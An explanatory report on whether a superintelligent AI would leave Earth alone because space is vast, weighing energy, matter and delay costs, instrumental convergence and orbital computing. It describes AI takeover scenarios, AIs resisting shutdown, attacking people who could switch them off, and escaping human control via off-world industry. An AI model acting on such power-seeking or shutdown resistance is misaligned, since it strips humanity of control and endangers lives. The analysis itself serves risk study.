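# Would a superintelligence leave Earth alone because space is so large?

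## The claim, and the questions that decide it

Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans also expect it to leave Earth alone, because Earth has such a small share of the available energy and matter. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly all of the Solar System's matter is also outside Earth, and there are other stars beyond it. On their view, an AI that can build in space would have little reason to want the one small planet that already has people on it.

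Researchers do not know how to make sure that a highly capable AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended. If the argument works, the size of space would protect humanity even if they failed. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the claim as common among "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he answers that sparing Earth would still mean giving up some resources, which a superintelligence would not do without a reason.

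### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans, and than humanity together, at nearly every task that matters for getting what it wants. Nobody has built one. By this definition, it need not be wise or kind. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. His deliberately silly examples include a mind of enormous ability whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

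Either of those would be an indifferent AI, one whose goals give no weight to what happens to humans or to Earth. Unlike a hostile AI, an indifferent one does not aim to hurt anyone, but people and their planet matter to it only as help, hindrance or raw material.

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option it expects to serve its goals best, however small the gain. In the formal version the agent gives every possible outcome a number u, its utility. It then scores each plan by weighting those numbers by how likely the plan is to lead to each outcome:

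expected utility of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome under the plan × u of the outcome)

The agent picks the plan with the highest score, even if the next-best plan differs only in the ninth decimal place, so a share as small as one part in 2.2 billion can matter to it. An AI with a satiable goal, by contrast, can fully meet that goal with limited resources, after which more resources add nothing.

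Maximizing and indifference are separate properties. A maximizer could value human welfare above everything else, and an AI indifferent to humans could have a limited goal that it soon finishes. People who argue about Earth's fate often picture an AI with both properties, such as Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi endlessly, without saying that they are making two assumptions.

The last term is the Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture much or all of its light. An AI could move all its industry off Earth into such a swarm and still take the sunlight headed for Earth.

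### Why an AI would want resources at all

The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a 2008 talk that he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off, and it would try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

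Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in 2012: some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. Likewise, saying that an AI "wants" matter or sunlight means only that having them would help it achieve its other goals. Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would not settle for a modest amount of resources even if it had no rivals. With mature technology it could turn matter and energy into more computing, backups or defences, and such projects could use up "far more than one planet's worth of resources".

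Later researchers tried to prove results of this kind mathematically, and philosophers have since questioned how much the proofs show. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether an agent with randomly drawn final goals would be more likely than not to seek power, including resources. He finds at least some truth in the idea, but also that it often predicts little, because in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and a superintelligence deciding what to do with the Solar System is close to that case. The result depends on treating the agent as a maximizer, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption.

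Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that agents will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for many goals, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good objection to the assumption that AIs will be ruthless, but it gives less support to the hope that an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone. An indifferent AI, by definition, lacks the scruples about other people that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, so something else would have to restrain it.

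The thesis can support either answer about Earth. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) observes that most resources are in space and concludes that AI systems will have reason to explore it. He also writes that they will aim to make every joule and every atom count. Both predictions come from the same reasoning, so anyone who relies on the first should also consider the second.

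### Three claims that people run together

"Space is big, so Earth will be fine" can mean at least three things:

1. AIs will go elsewhere and ignore Earth.
2. Even an indifferent AI will leave Earth alone, because Earth is worth so little to it.
3. An AI with very slight concern for humans will spare Earth, because sparing it costs so little.

They all start from the same lopsided ratio and end with Earth intact, which is probably why they blur. But they need different evidence.

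The claim that AIs will go elsewhere is a prediction about logistics. The physicist Frank Tipler and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have both defended versions of it. Suppose two AIs each decide that their future lies in the asteroid belt. One launches a few small self-copying factories and leaves. The other first covers a continent with industrial plants and uses the oceans as coolant, because that gets it to the asteroids sooner. Both go elsewhere, but people can still live on Earth only in the first case. Which case is more likely depends on the resources needed for launch, building times and where the useful materials are. "Elsewhere" may also be close by. The essay *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so the obvious place for an AI to go is the star that Earth depends on.

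The claim is that an indifferent AI, though nearby and able to use Earth, wouldn't bother. Similarly, a person might walk past a one-cent coin because a cent isn't worth the effort of stooping. But if a conveyor belt were about to tip the same coin into their pocket, leaving it alone would take effort. Earth's share, one part in 2.2 billion, corresponds only to the size of the coin. The answer also depends on how much effort using Earth would take compared with sparing it, and on whether the AI's goals ever run out of uses for more resources.

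An AI might leave Earth alone out of slight concern, a motive to help humans just strong enough that it would give up a very small share of its resources. The forum essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually be able to reach. If it took one billionth, an AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for humans would be offering a thousand times what was needed, while an AI willing to give up a trillionth would be offering only a thousandth of it. Which of these AIs people get depends on what training does to an AI's motives, and perhaps on what others would offer it, neither of which astronomy can show.

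A person can consistently reject one of these claims and accept another. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, for example, predicts that AIs with effectively all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, but it also says that an extremely small motive could be enough to prevent most of those deaths.

In practice, people switch between these claims. Yudkowsky complains in his essay that when he argues that a superintelligence won't give up sunlight for no reason, people reply that it will love us like parents, and that if he had argued against the love, they would have replied that the Solar System is large. One commenter under the forum copy of *The Sun is big* wished the title had made its narrow target clear, since many people there expect a superintelligence to spare humanity for some other reason. Another split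 the wider case into steps: people build a superintelligence, it does not value humans for their own sake, and it kills them. On that reading, the essay addresses only people who accept the second step but hope the size of space will prevent the third. Those who doubt the second step are making a different argument, which needs its own answer.

### What being left alone could mean

The outcome is also ambiguous. Sparing Earth means leaving the planet fit for human life, including its air, oceans, climate and sunlight. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes three ways humans could survive and treats this as the one that would require the AI to give up the most.

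In a scenario that takes fewer resources, the AI boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in shelters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That figure covers only the power their bodies use. As a commenter on *The Sun is big* pointed out, in an economy that is taking Earth apart, breathable air, food and a protected environment are no longer freely available and become complicated products that take a lot of resources to make.

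The AI could use even fewer resources by keeping humans only as uploads, copying each person's mind from the brain and running it on a computer. The *Notes* guess that this might take about one trillionth of the reachable resources, or less. People disagree about whether this counts as survival. The *Notes* count an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking it over.

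Keeping humans as uploads would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, which weakens the hope that an AI would spare the planet because doing so takes so little. If the AI cares only that humans continue to exist in some form, it has a reason to choose uploads over preserving oceans and forests. So even if an AI would keep humanity alive, it might not spare Earth.

None of the three outcomes gives humanity control of the future. Most of this discussion assumes a takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power held by any civilization from Earth. People living on an untouched Earth afterwards would be there because the AIs allowed it. One commenter on *The Sun is big* described humans in that position as "pets at best", who might have great freedom in their own lives but whose decisions would no longer affect where civilization went. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known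 argument about AI risk, as Thorstad lays it out, humanity permanently loses power, and that loss is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies.

### The order of the questions

The answers depend on one another, so it helps to take the questions in this order:

1. Would AIs move to space, and what would they use first? If they would leave early, take little and not come back for the sunlight, most of the other questions hardly matter.
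2. What would sparing Earth cost them? The bill has entries for energy, matter and time, and time may be the largest. An AI that expands later or more slowly so as not to harm Earth loses a share of everything it could ever have reached, which is called the delay cost.
3. What would their industry do to Earth if they took no care? A planet can become unlivable through heat or lost sunlight without anyone setting out to use it, so an AI that ignores Earth may still fail to spare it.
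4. Would an indifferent AI pay the cost anyway?
5. If it would not, how much concern for humans would change its mind, and is an AI likely to have that much, of a kind that humans would welcome?
6. Could someone else make it worth the AI's while, such as a trading partner, an alien civilization or whoever might be running a simulation?
7. What do threats and rivals add? An AI that could easily afford to spare Earth might still attack people who could switch it off, or find that it cannot slow down while other AIs are racing it for the same resources.

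## Whether AIs would move to space, and what they would use first

By the early 1990s, researchers were predicting that intelligent machines would settle space. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that "space will be theirs" as machines become smarter. He and the others are probably right that AIs would go there, but it is less clear, even from their own writings, whether Earth would be any safer.

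### The case for migration

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how companies run entirely by robots might move to space. They start out near cities, then shift to cheaper sites that people find too hot, dry, poisonous or remote. Human voters put high taxes on large, dangerous plants on Earth, while competition forces the companies to run ever bigger research projects, so they take the projects into space. Vacuum and constant sunlight kill living things but suit electronics and optics. A company would only have to send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where the colony could use local material and energy to grow to almost any size.

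In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) starts from the fact that the Sun will one day engulf Earth. He sees no reason for humans and AIs to fight, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares them to the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back.

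The comparison weakens his argument, because humans spread from East Africa to the rest of the world without emptying the place they came from. Kenya, Ethiopia and Tanzania, which the valley runs through, together have well over 200 million inhabitants, who farm, mine and build there. An AI that expanded the same way would have both the asteroids and Earth, and owning more elsewhere wouldn't make Earth's resources worthless to a maximizer.

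Tipler's second argument doesn't depend on the size of space. He expects AIs to be peaceful because science depends on the free exchange of ideas and AIs will be "born" with a scientific attitude. But he doesn't expect Earth to last as it is. He thinks AIs may take other planets apart, and that the last humans will survive as uploads, along with a copy of the biosphere.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, puts more weight on resources. In a talk that TelecomTV reported in *Moonshot* (2017), he said AIs will realize that most resources are in space rather than in Earth's "thin film of biosphere." A year earlier he had predicted trillions of self-copying robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. But in the 2017 talk he also said that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light and the rest escapes,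 adding, "It's not going to stay like that." AIs that gathered the rest of that light would still be in Earth's neighbourhood.

Schmidhuber has also given a reason to doubt that AIs would ignore nearby resources. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview, he wrote that people will build AIs with many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and that physics and the availability of resources will determine which AIs multiply. If so, an AI that used both Earth and the asteroids would tend to multiply more than one that used only the asteroids.

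### Sunlight, asteroids and cold

The best physical reason to move to space is sunlight. A solar panel in space has no clouds above it, and in the right orbit it has almost no night. One such orbit follows the line between day and night around the planet, so a satellite there rarely passes through Earth's shadow. In a Google study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate that a panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as a panel at mid-latitude on Earth.

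That figure is easy to check. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so a square metre that faced the Sun all year would receive about 11,900 kilowatt-hours. That is about eight times the 1,500 kilowatt-hours that a square metre of panel ordinarily receives in a year in a temperate country. An AI with cheap robots could match the gain by putting eight panels on the ground for every one in orbit. The ratio of 2.2 billion compares the Sun's total output with the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it matters only to an AI that is running out of sunlight on Earth.

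An AI on Earth would not run out of solar energy for some time. The Sun's output is more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of that output, which is still about 45,000 times the electricity humanity generates. An industry that began by using all of today's electricity and doubled its use every year would take more than 15 years to need that much.

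Asteroids are less attractive than they might seem, because the whole asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass. Earth has roughly 2,500 times as much matter as the belt. Asteroids do have advantages. Gravity on a small asteroid is so weak that a machine can lift material off it with very little energy, and some asteroids have accessible metals of the kind that sank to the core on Earth. This would suit an AI that wanted to build large things in space, but it would not be a reason to consider Earth poor in matter.

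The third attraction is cold. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and deep space is only a few degrees above absolute zero. But vacuum is a very good insulator, which is why makers of thermos flasks use it. On Earth, air or water flowing past a machine carries its heat away. In a vacuum nothing flows past, so the machine can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light, from a large surface. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out how large, using the standard law for thermal radiation:

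heat radiated = ε × η × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the radiator's area, T is its temperature in kelvins, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and η is the share of its view that is open sky. With ε at 0.9, η at 0.85 and a radiator at 350 kelvins (77 °C), each square metre sheds about 650 watts, so a megawatt of heat would need about 1,500 square metres. A radiator in Earth orbit also absorbs heat from the Sun and Earth, and the rest of the spacecraft uses power too. Turyshev's base case therefore needs 2,500 square metres of radiator for each megawatt of computing, plus 5,640 square metres of solar panels. Together they are a little larger than a football pitch.

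Other engineers get similar areas. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a radiator of about two metres by three that sheds two kilowatts, which works out to about 3,000 square metres per megawatt. That radiator weighs only about five kilograms, though, so its weight per square metre is less than half the lowest in Turyshev's range.

A colder computer could use less energy, but because of the fourth power in the formula, it would need a much larger radiator. The theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer at half the temperature could in principle do twice as much with each joule. But a radiator at half the temperature sheds only a sixteenth as much heat per square metre. For the same amount of computing, the colder machine produces half the heat but needs eight times the radiator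 area. Today's chips use far more than the minimum energy anyway, and radiators stay cold most easily far from the Sun, where sunlight is weak.

On Earth, a machine could get rid of the same megawatt of heat by evaporating about 0.4 litres of water a second. If an AI didn't mind what happened to the oceans, they would be a better heat sink than the vacuum of space, and they are already next to the machines.

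### Computing in orbit in late 2026

Companies have begun to test some of this. On 1 October 2026 a SpaceX rocket launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, Google's research programme on AI computing in space. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips. Google wants to see how they cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026). The experiments will last a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, 2026). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already tested such chips on the ground with a proton beam. The memory, the part most sensitive to accumulated radiation, began to behave irregularly only at almost three times the dose the researchers expect over five years in orbit. In November Google booked a larger rocket for more Suncatcher satellites (Jewett,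 *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

The plans are far bigger than anything that has flown. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-center satellites, called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, and the Chinese company Adaspace has similar ideas (*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, 2026).

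Computing in orbit uses very little power compared with data centers on the ground. US data centers drew an average of 20 gigawatts in 2023, and Turyshev cites projections of 37 to 66 gigawatts for 2028. If each of the four chips on Google's prototype satellite used a kilowatt, including its supporting electronics, the satellite would draw 4 kilowatts for computing, about one five-millionth of the 2023 figure.

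The number of launches limits how fast that can change. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches a year. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. In a rough calculation using Turyshev's estimates, if each of those launches carried 100 tonnes of data-center satellites, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, they would add about 0.36 gigawatts a year. The projections for US data centers imply growth of 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year. On the same assumptions, adding 100 gigawatts would take 40,000 launches, so SpaceX must be counting on much lighter satellites, bigger loads or both.

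Orbital computing also costs more for now. In the four independent cost models Canales reviewed, a data center in orbit costs from about 1.5 times to over three times as much as an equally powerful one on Earth. Canales, who used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to refuse the licence, expects a pilot fleet at most. Google's team is more hopeful. They calculate that if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about $810 for each year of a satellite's life, within the $570 to $3,000 a year that US data centers pay for a kilowatt of electricity. They think prices could fall that far by about 2035 if Starship flies some 180 times a year. Their comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Turyshev allows only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction together, and a Falcon 9 launch alone now costs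 several times that.

The prices mostly wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. They depend on human engineers, human wages and rockets that lift everything from the ground, whereas a superintelligence might make its satellites out of asteroids. The radiation law would still apply, since it holds for any machine. The starting point would also be the same if someone built a superintelligence in the next few years, because almost all the computers it could run on would be on Earth.

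The companies' motives are weaker evidence of what an AI would do than they seem, because some of the best reasons for a company to leave Earth would not apply to an AI that had taken over. Orbit lets companies avoid the long wait for grid connections and power lines that delays data centers on the ground. It also lets them avoid growing local opposition, which *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions as part of the background to Google's test. These pressures come from other people, like the taxes that drive Moravec's robot companies off the planet, and such an AI would not need a permit or have to pay taxes.

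### An AI can use both

A superintelligence could expand into space without abandoning Earth. Google is testing a satellite while it continues to run data centers on the ground, and a superintelligence could do the same on a much larger scale. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* argues that the AI would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant and turn matter into probes, and that leaving these resources unused would slow it down.

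The mines, factories, power stations, chip plants and launch pads are also on Earth. Suppose an AI takes over a billion tonnes of machinery on Earth and sends a 100-tonne seed to an asteroid. The seed has to double about 23 times to reach a billion tonnes. If it doubles once a year, that will take about 23 years. For most of that time, nearly everything the AI can build or compute with is on Earth, and every extra rocket it sends has to come from there.

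A defender of the migration view could reply that a superintelligence would make much faster seeds. If the seed doubled every month, it would catch up in about two years, perhaps before the AI had done much damage at home. This is a fair point, and nobody knows how fast such machines could copy themselves. But an AI that can make factories double every month on an asteroid can probably do something similar in a desert or on the sea floor, without having to travel first. Faster copying shortens how long the AI depends on Earth, but also increases what it can do to Earth in that time.

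An AI would not necessarily use the resources in space first just because most resources are there, though people in this debate often assume it would. About 97% of the water on Earth is in the oceans, yet people drank from rivers, lakes and wells for thousands of years before they desalinated any of it, because fresh water was close and easy to use. Someone who knew only that figure might have predicted that humans would leave the rivers alone. Once desalination became practical, cities that adopted it usually kept using their rivers too.

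Migration could protect Earth, at least for a while, if people still controlled the planet and could make trouble for an AI that damaged it. The asteroids might then be the easier option. In Moravec's story, people have this power through votes, taxes and robots' built-in laws, which oblige the robots to obey. The protection comes from human power, and the size of space only makes it easier for the AI to comply with human demands.

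### Machines that come back

Moravec did not think the protection would last. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec described a company that fails and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. The result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition makes these machines evolve quickly, and before long they turn all the material around them into more machines and use all the available sunlight. They soon overtake the machines on Earth and, in Platt's paraphrase, start to want the planet for themselves. Moravec did not expect humanity to "last long under these conditions".

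He was cheerful about this and expected the takeover to be swift and painless. He thought the machines would be interested enough in their ancestors to recreate human civilization as a simulation. In this report's terms, humans would survive as uploads at best, and the AIs would not have spared Earth.

The 1992 essay already explained why the machines would return. As they grow, undeveloped frontier makes up less and less of their territory, and success depends more and more on making better use of the matter they can already reach. Space is most abundant at the start, when there are few machines, and Earth would look more attractive as the rest filled up. In *The Age of Robots* Moravec suggested that the laws obliging robot companies to suppress outlaws might have to grow into a planetary defence, which he would not have proposed if he expected the machines to "never look back".

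His forecast could be wrong too. It assumes many competing machines that copy themselves and change without limit. A single AI with firm control of its own colonies might not behave like wildlife, but it could still use Earth before leaving.

### Would developing space first help?

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) gives reasons for not being very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. One is that an AI able to rewrite its own wants might stop needing more resources. In a passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he adds that people should also try to reduce real competition between humans and AIs over scarce resources. He suggests doing this partly by speeding up the development of space, which is hostile to humans but much less so to robots and computers.

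Whether Smith's proposal would work depends on which AIs he means. A company that needs one gigawatt of computing, pays its bills and obeys the law will move to orbit if that becomes cheaper than staying on the ground. The land, water and electricity it would have used then stay available to people. For AIs that behave like this company, the proposal relies on ordinary economics and could do some good well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

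An indifferent maximizer with no one to stop it has no fixed amount of resources that would be enough. If it had a thriving industry in orbit, it could expand from there and still use the factories, mines and oceans on Earth. Easier access to space would let it build a Dyson swarm sooner, and it would have no more reason than before to leave any sunlight for Earth. The proposal changes how much this AI would give up by sparing Earth, but doesn't give it a motive to do so.

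The proposal could make the most difference for an AI somewhere in between, one that cares slightly about humans or needs some cooperation from them. Such an AI might want to spare Earth but find that getting started without stripping the planet would take too long. If mines, power and factories already existed in space, it could expand from there and lose less time by leaving Earth alone.

But moving to space could also make an AI harder for people to control. While its computers and power stations are on Earth, it may need people to keep them running, and people can cut the power or block a delivery. An industrial base among the asteroids that could repair and copy itself would end that dependence, and human police could not easily reach it. Moravec's wildlife begins in that kind of place. Building such a base would also take time. SpaceX's licence does not require the first Starmind satellite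 to fly until 2033, and satellites in low orbit that carry chips made on Earth are still a long way from mines and factories that can run without Earth.

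## Estimating what sparing Earth would cost in energy, matter and time

An AI that had just taken over would own little besides Earth. If it later collected all the Sun's light, Earth would account for one part in 2.2 billion of its energy, and if it settled other galaxies, a far smaller share. Any estimate of what the AI would give up by sparing Earth therefore needs a stated point of comparison. It should also include the energy and matter the AI could get from the planet, and the earlier start on everything else that using it would allow.

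### Energy

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, a ball of radius R, blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR². Earth's share is the disc divided by the sphere:

Earth's share = πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth's radius, R, is 6.37 million metres and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 billion metres, so Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure and compares leaving Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

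The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. Eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Plants turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food energy, so growing the food would take roughly a hundred times as much power, which is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Once an AI had a Dyson swarm, Earth's share of sunlight would add very little, even for perhaps the most ambitious use of the swarm, sending self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated the energy this would take. In one version, each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a fusion rocket for braking, and leaves at 80% of the speed of light. Launching two probes at each of 762 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's entire output.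 Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach Earth would lengthen the launch by about ten microseconds. With 500-tonne replicators, the launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, and the gap would add less than three minutes.

An AI that used only the sunlight reaching Earth would need about 1.5 million years to power the same launch that a swarm could power in six hours. The time saved gives an AI with plans on this scale a very strong reason to build a swarm, but almost no reason to include Earth's light in it.

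### Matter

Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, though only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. Venus has most of the rest of the rocky planets' mass. Jupiter and Saturn are much heavier but consist mostly of hydrogen and helium. An AI that needed iron, silicon and aluminium, and couldn't yet mine the Sun or the cores of the giant planets, would give up about half of its best supply by sparing Earth. That fraction is about a billion times larger than the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

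The Sun contains several thousand Earths' worth of elements heavier than helium. An AI that learned to extract them would no longer be short of metal, but lifting them out against the Sun's gravity would take an enormous amount of energy.

Whether an AI would run short before then depends on what it wants to build. It could build a Dyson swarm without using Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg propose to make one from Mercury, which has about an eighteenth of Earth's mass. Half of Mercury, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts would probably be enough. Mercury is also easier to take apart. Pulling all its matter free of its own gravity would take about 80 minutes of the Sun's total output, compared with about a week's output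 for Earth.

An AI that wanted as many computers as possible, rather than just light collectors, would have a use for Earth's rock too. Taking just the top kilometre of the whole surface, including the sea floor, would make the planet unlivable, and that layer is only about 0.02% of Earth's mass.

Living things are another source of energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares cites an old calculation from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This holds up for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them would release around 2 × 10²² joules, or about 10⁸ joules per square metre of land. A square metre of land receives, on average, a little over 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day.

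How useful this would be depends on when the AI could burn it. The total is about 30 years of humanity's present energy use, so it could substantially help an AI with no more power than humanity uses now. Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in a little over a day, and the Sun emits it in about 50 microseconds, so an AI with a finished swarm would gain almost nothing from it.

### Time

Soares cares about that early energy because it might let an AI develop its technology or launch its probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. The same reasoning applies to Earth's factories, oceans and ores. An AI could still use the planet's rock after leaving it alone for a century, but it could never reach a galaxy that had moved too far away by then.

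Galaxies move out of reach because space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within about 16.5 billion light-years. If the sender waits a year, that radius shrinks by about one light-year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small percentage cut in the radius cuts the volume by three times that percentage:

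share lost per year ≈ 3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

This agrees with Ord, who gives the loss as about one part in 5 billion a year. He puts the number of reachable galaxies at 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. Multiplying 17.5 billion by the yearly share gives a loss of 3.2 galaxies a year, close to Ord's own figure of about three.

Slower probes don't much change the share of reach lost to delay. A probe that travels at half the speed of light can reach only half as far, but a year's delay also reduces its reach by only half a light-year, so the proportion lost stays the same. Ord finds that this holds for speeds from about 2% of the speed of light upwards.

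A month's delay would lose about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, or roughly a quarter of a galaxy. Using Ord's range for the number of stars in reach, that is between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion stars, though still a tiny share of the total. Ord argued in *The precipice* (2020) that humanity should judge such a loss for its own plans by its relative size, not its absolute size. An AI need not agree, and a maximizer that valued every galaxy equally would prefer to avoid the loss.

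Stars also burn fuel while an AI waits. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so an AI that lived on starlight and arrived a year later would lose about another 10⁻¹⁰ of that star's total light. Small stars last much longer, so it would lose a smaller fraction of theirs. If the AI had better ways to get energy out of matter, such as dropping it into black holes, the lost starlight would make little difference.

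The calculation relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Present measurements fit that model but don't rule out others. Ord explains that if the expansion did not keep accelerating, there might be no fixed limit on the galaxies an AI could reach, so a late start would not put any permanently out of reach. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and an AI would have more reason to hurry.

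The table compares the energy, matter and time a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth. The last column uses Ord's estimates that there are at least 10²¹ stars within reach and that together they give out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's light or mass | Share of everything in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
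| All of Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| All of Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ or less |
| One month | not comparable | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | not comparable | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An AI that will expand across the universe loses about a trillion times more resources by delaying one second than by permanently giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### The usual mistake

The sunlight share is only part of what a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth, though people on both sides of the argument often quote it as the whole. Optimists use it to show that the AI would lose almost nothing, while Yudkowsky writes that leaving a gap in the swarm would still lose it 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. That figure is correct for an AI that has already built its swarm and whose only income is sunlight, but it leaves out whatever the AI lost while building the swarm by not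 stripping Earth.

The mistake is easy to miss because Earth's share of the Sun's light happens to equal the share of galaxies an AI would lose by starting about two and a half years late. But the second share is of everything the AI could ever reach, which is about 10²⁰ times as large as the Sun's light.

Almost all the loss from delay comes before the AI sends out its probes. Once they have left, the AI at home could leave Earth alone forever and give up only the planet's sunlight and rock. So Earth would be in most danger early on, while the AI could still gain by hurrying.

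### How long would the delay be?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that he thinks an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year". He also guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. At a loss of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, those shares correspond to delays of two days and five and a half years, a range that includes a one-month delay.

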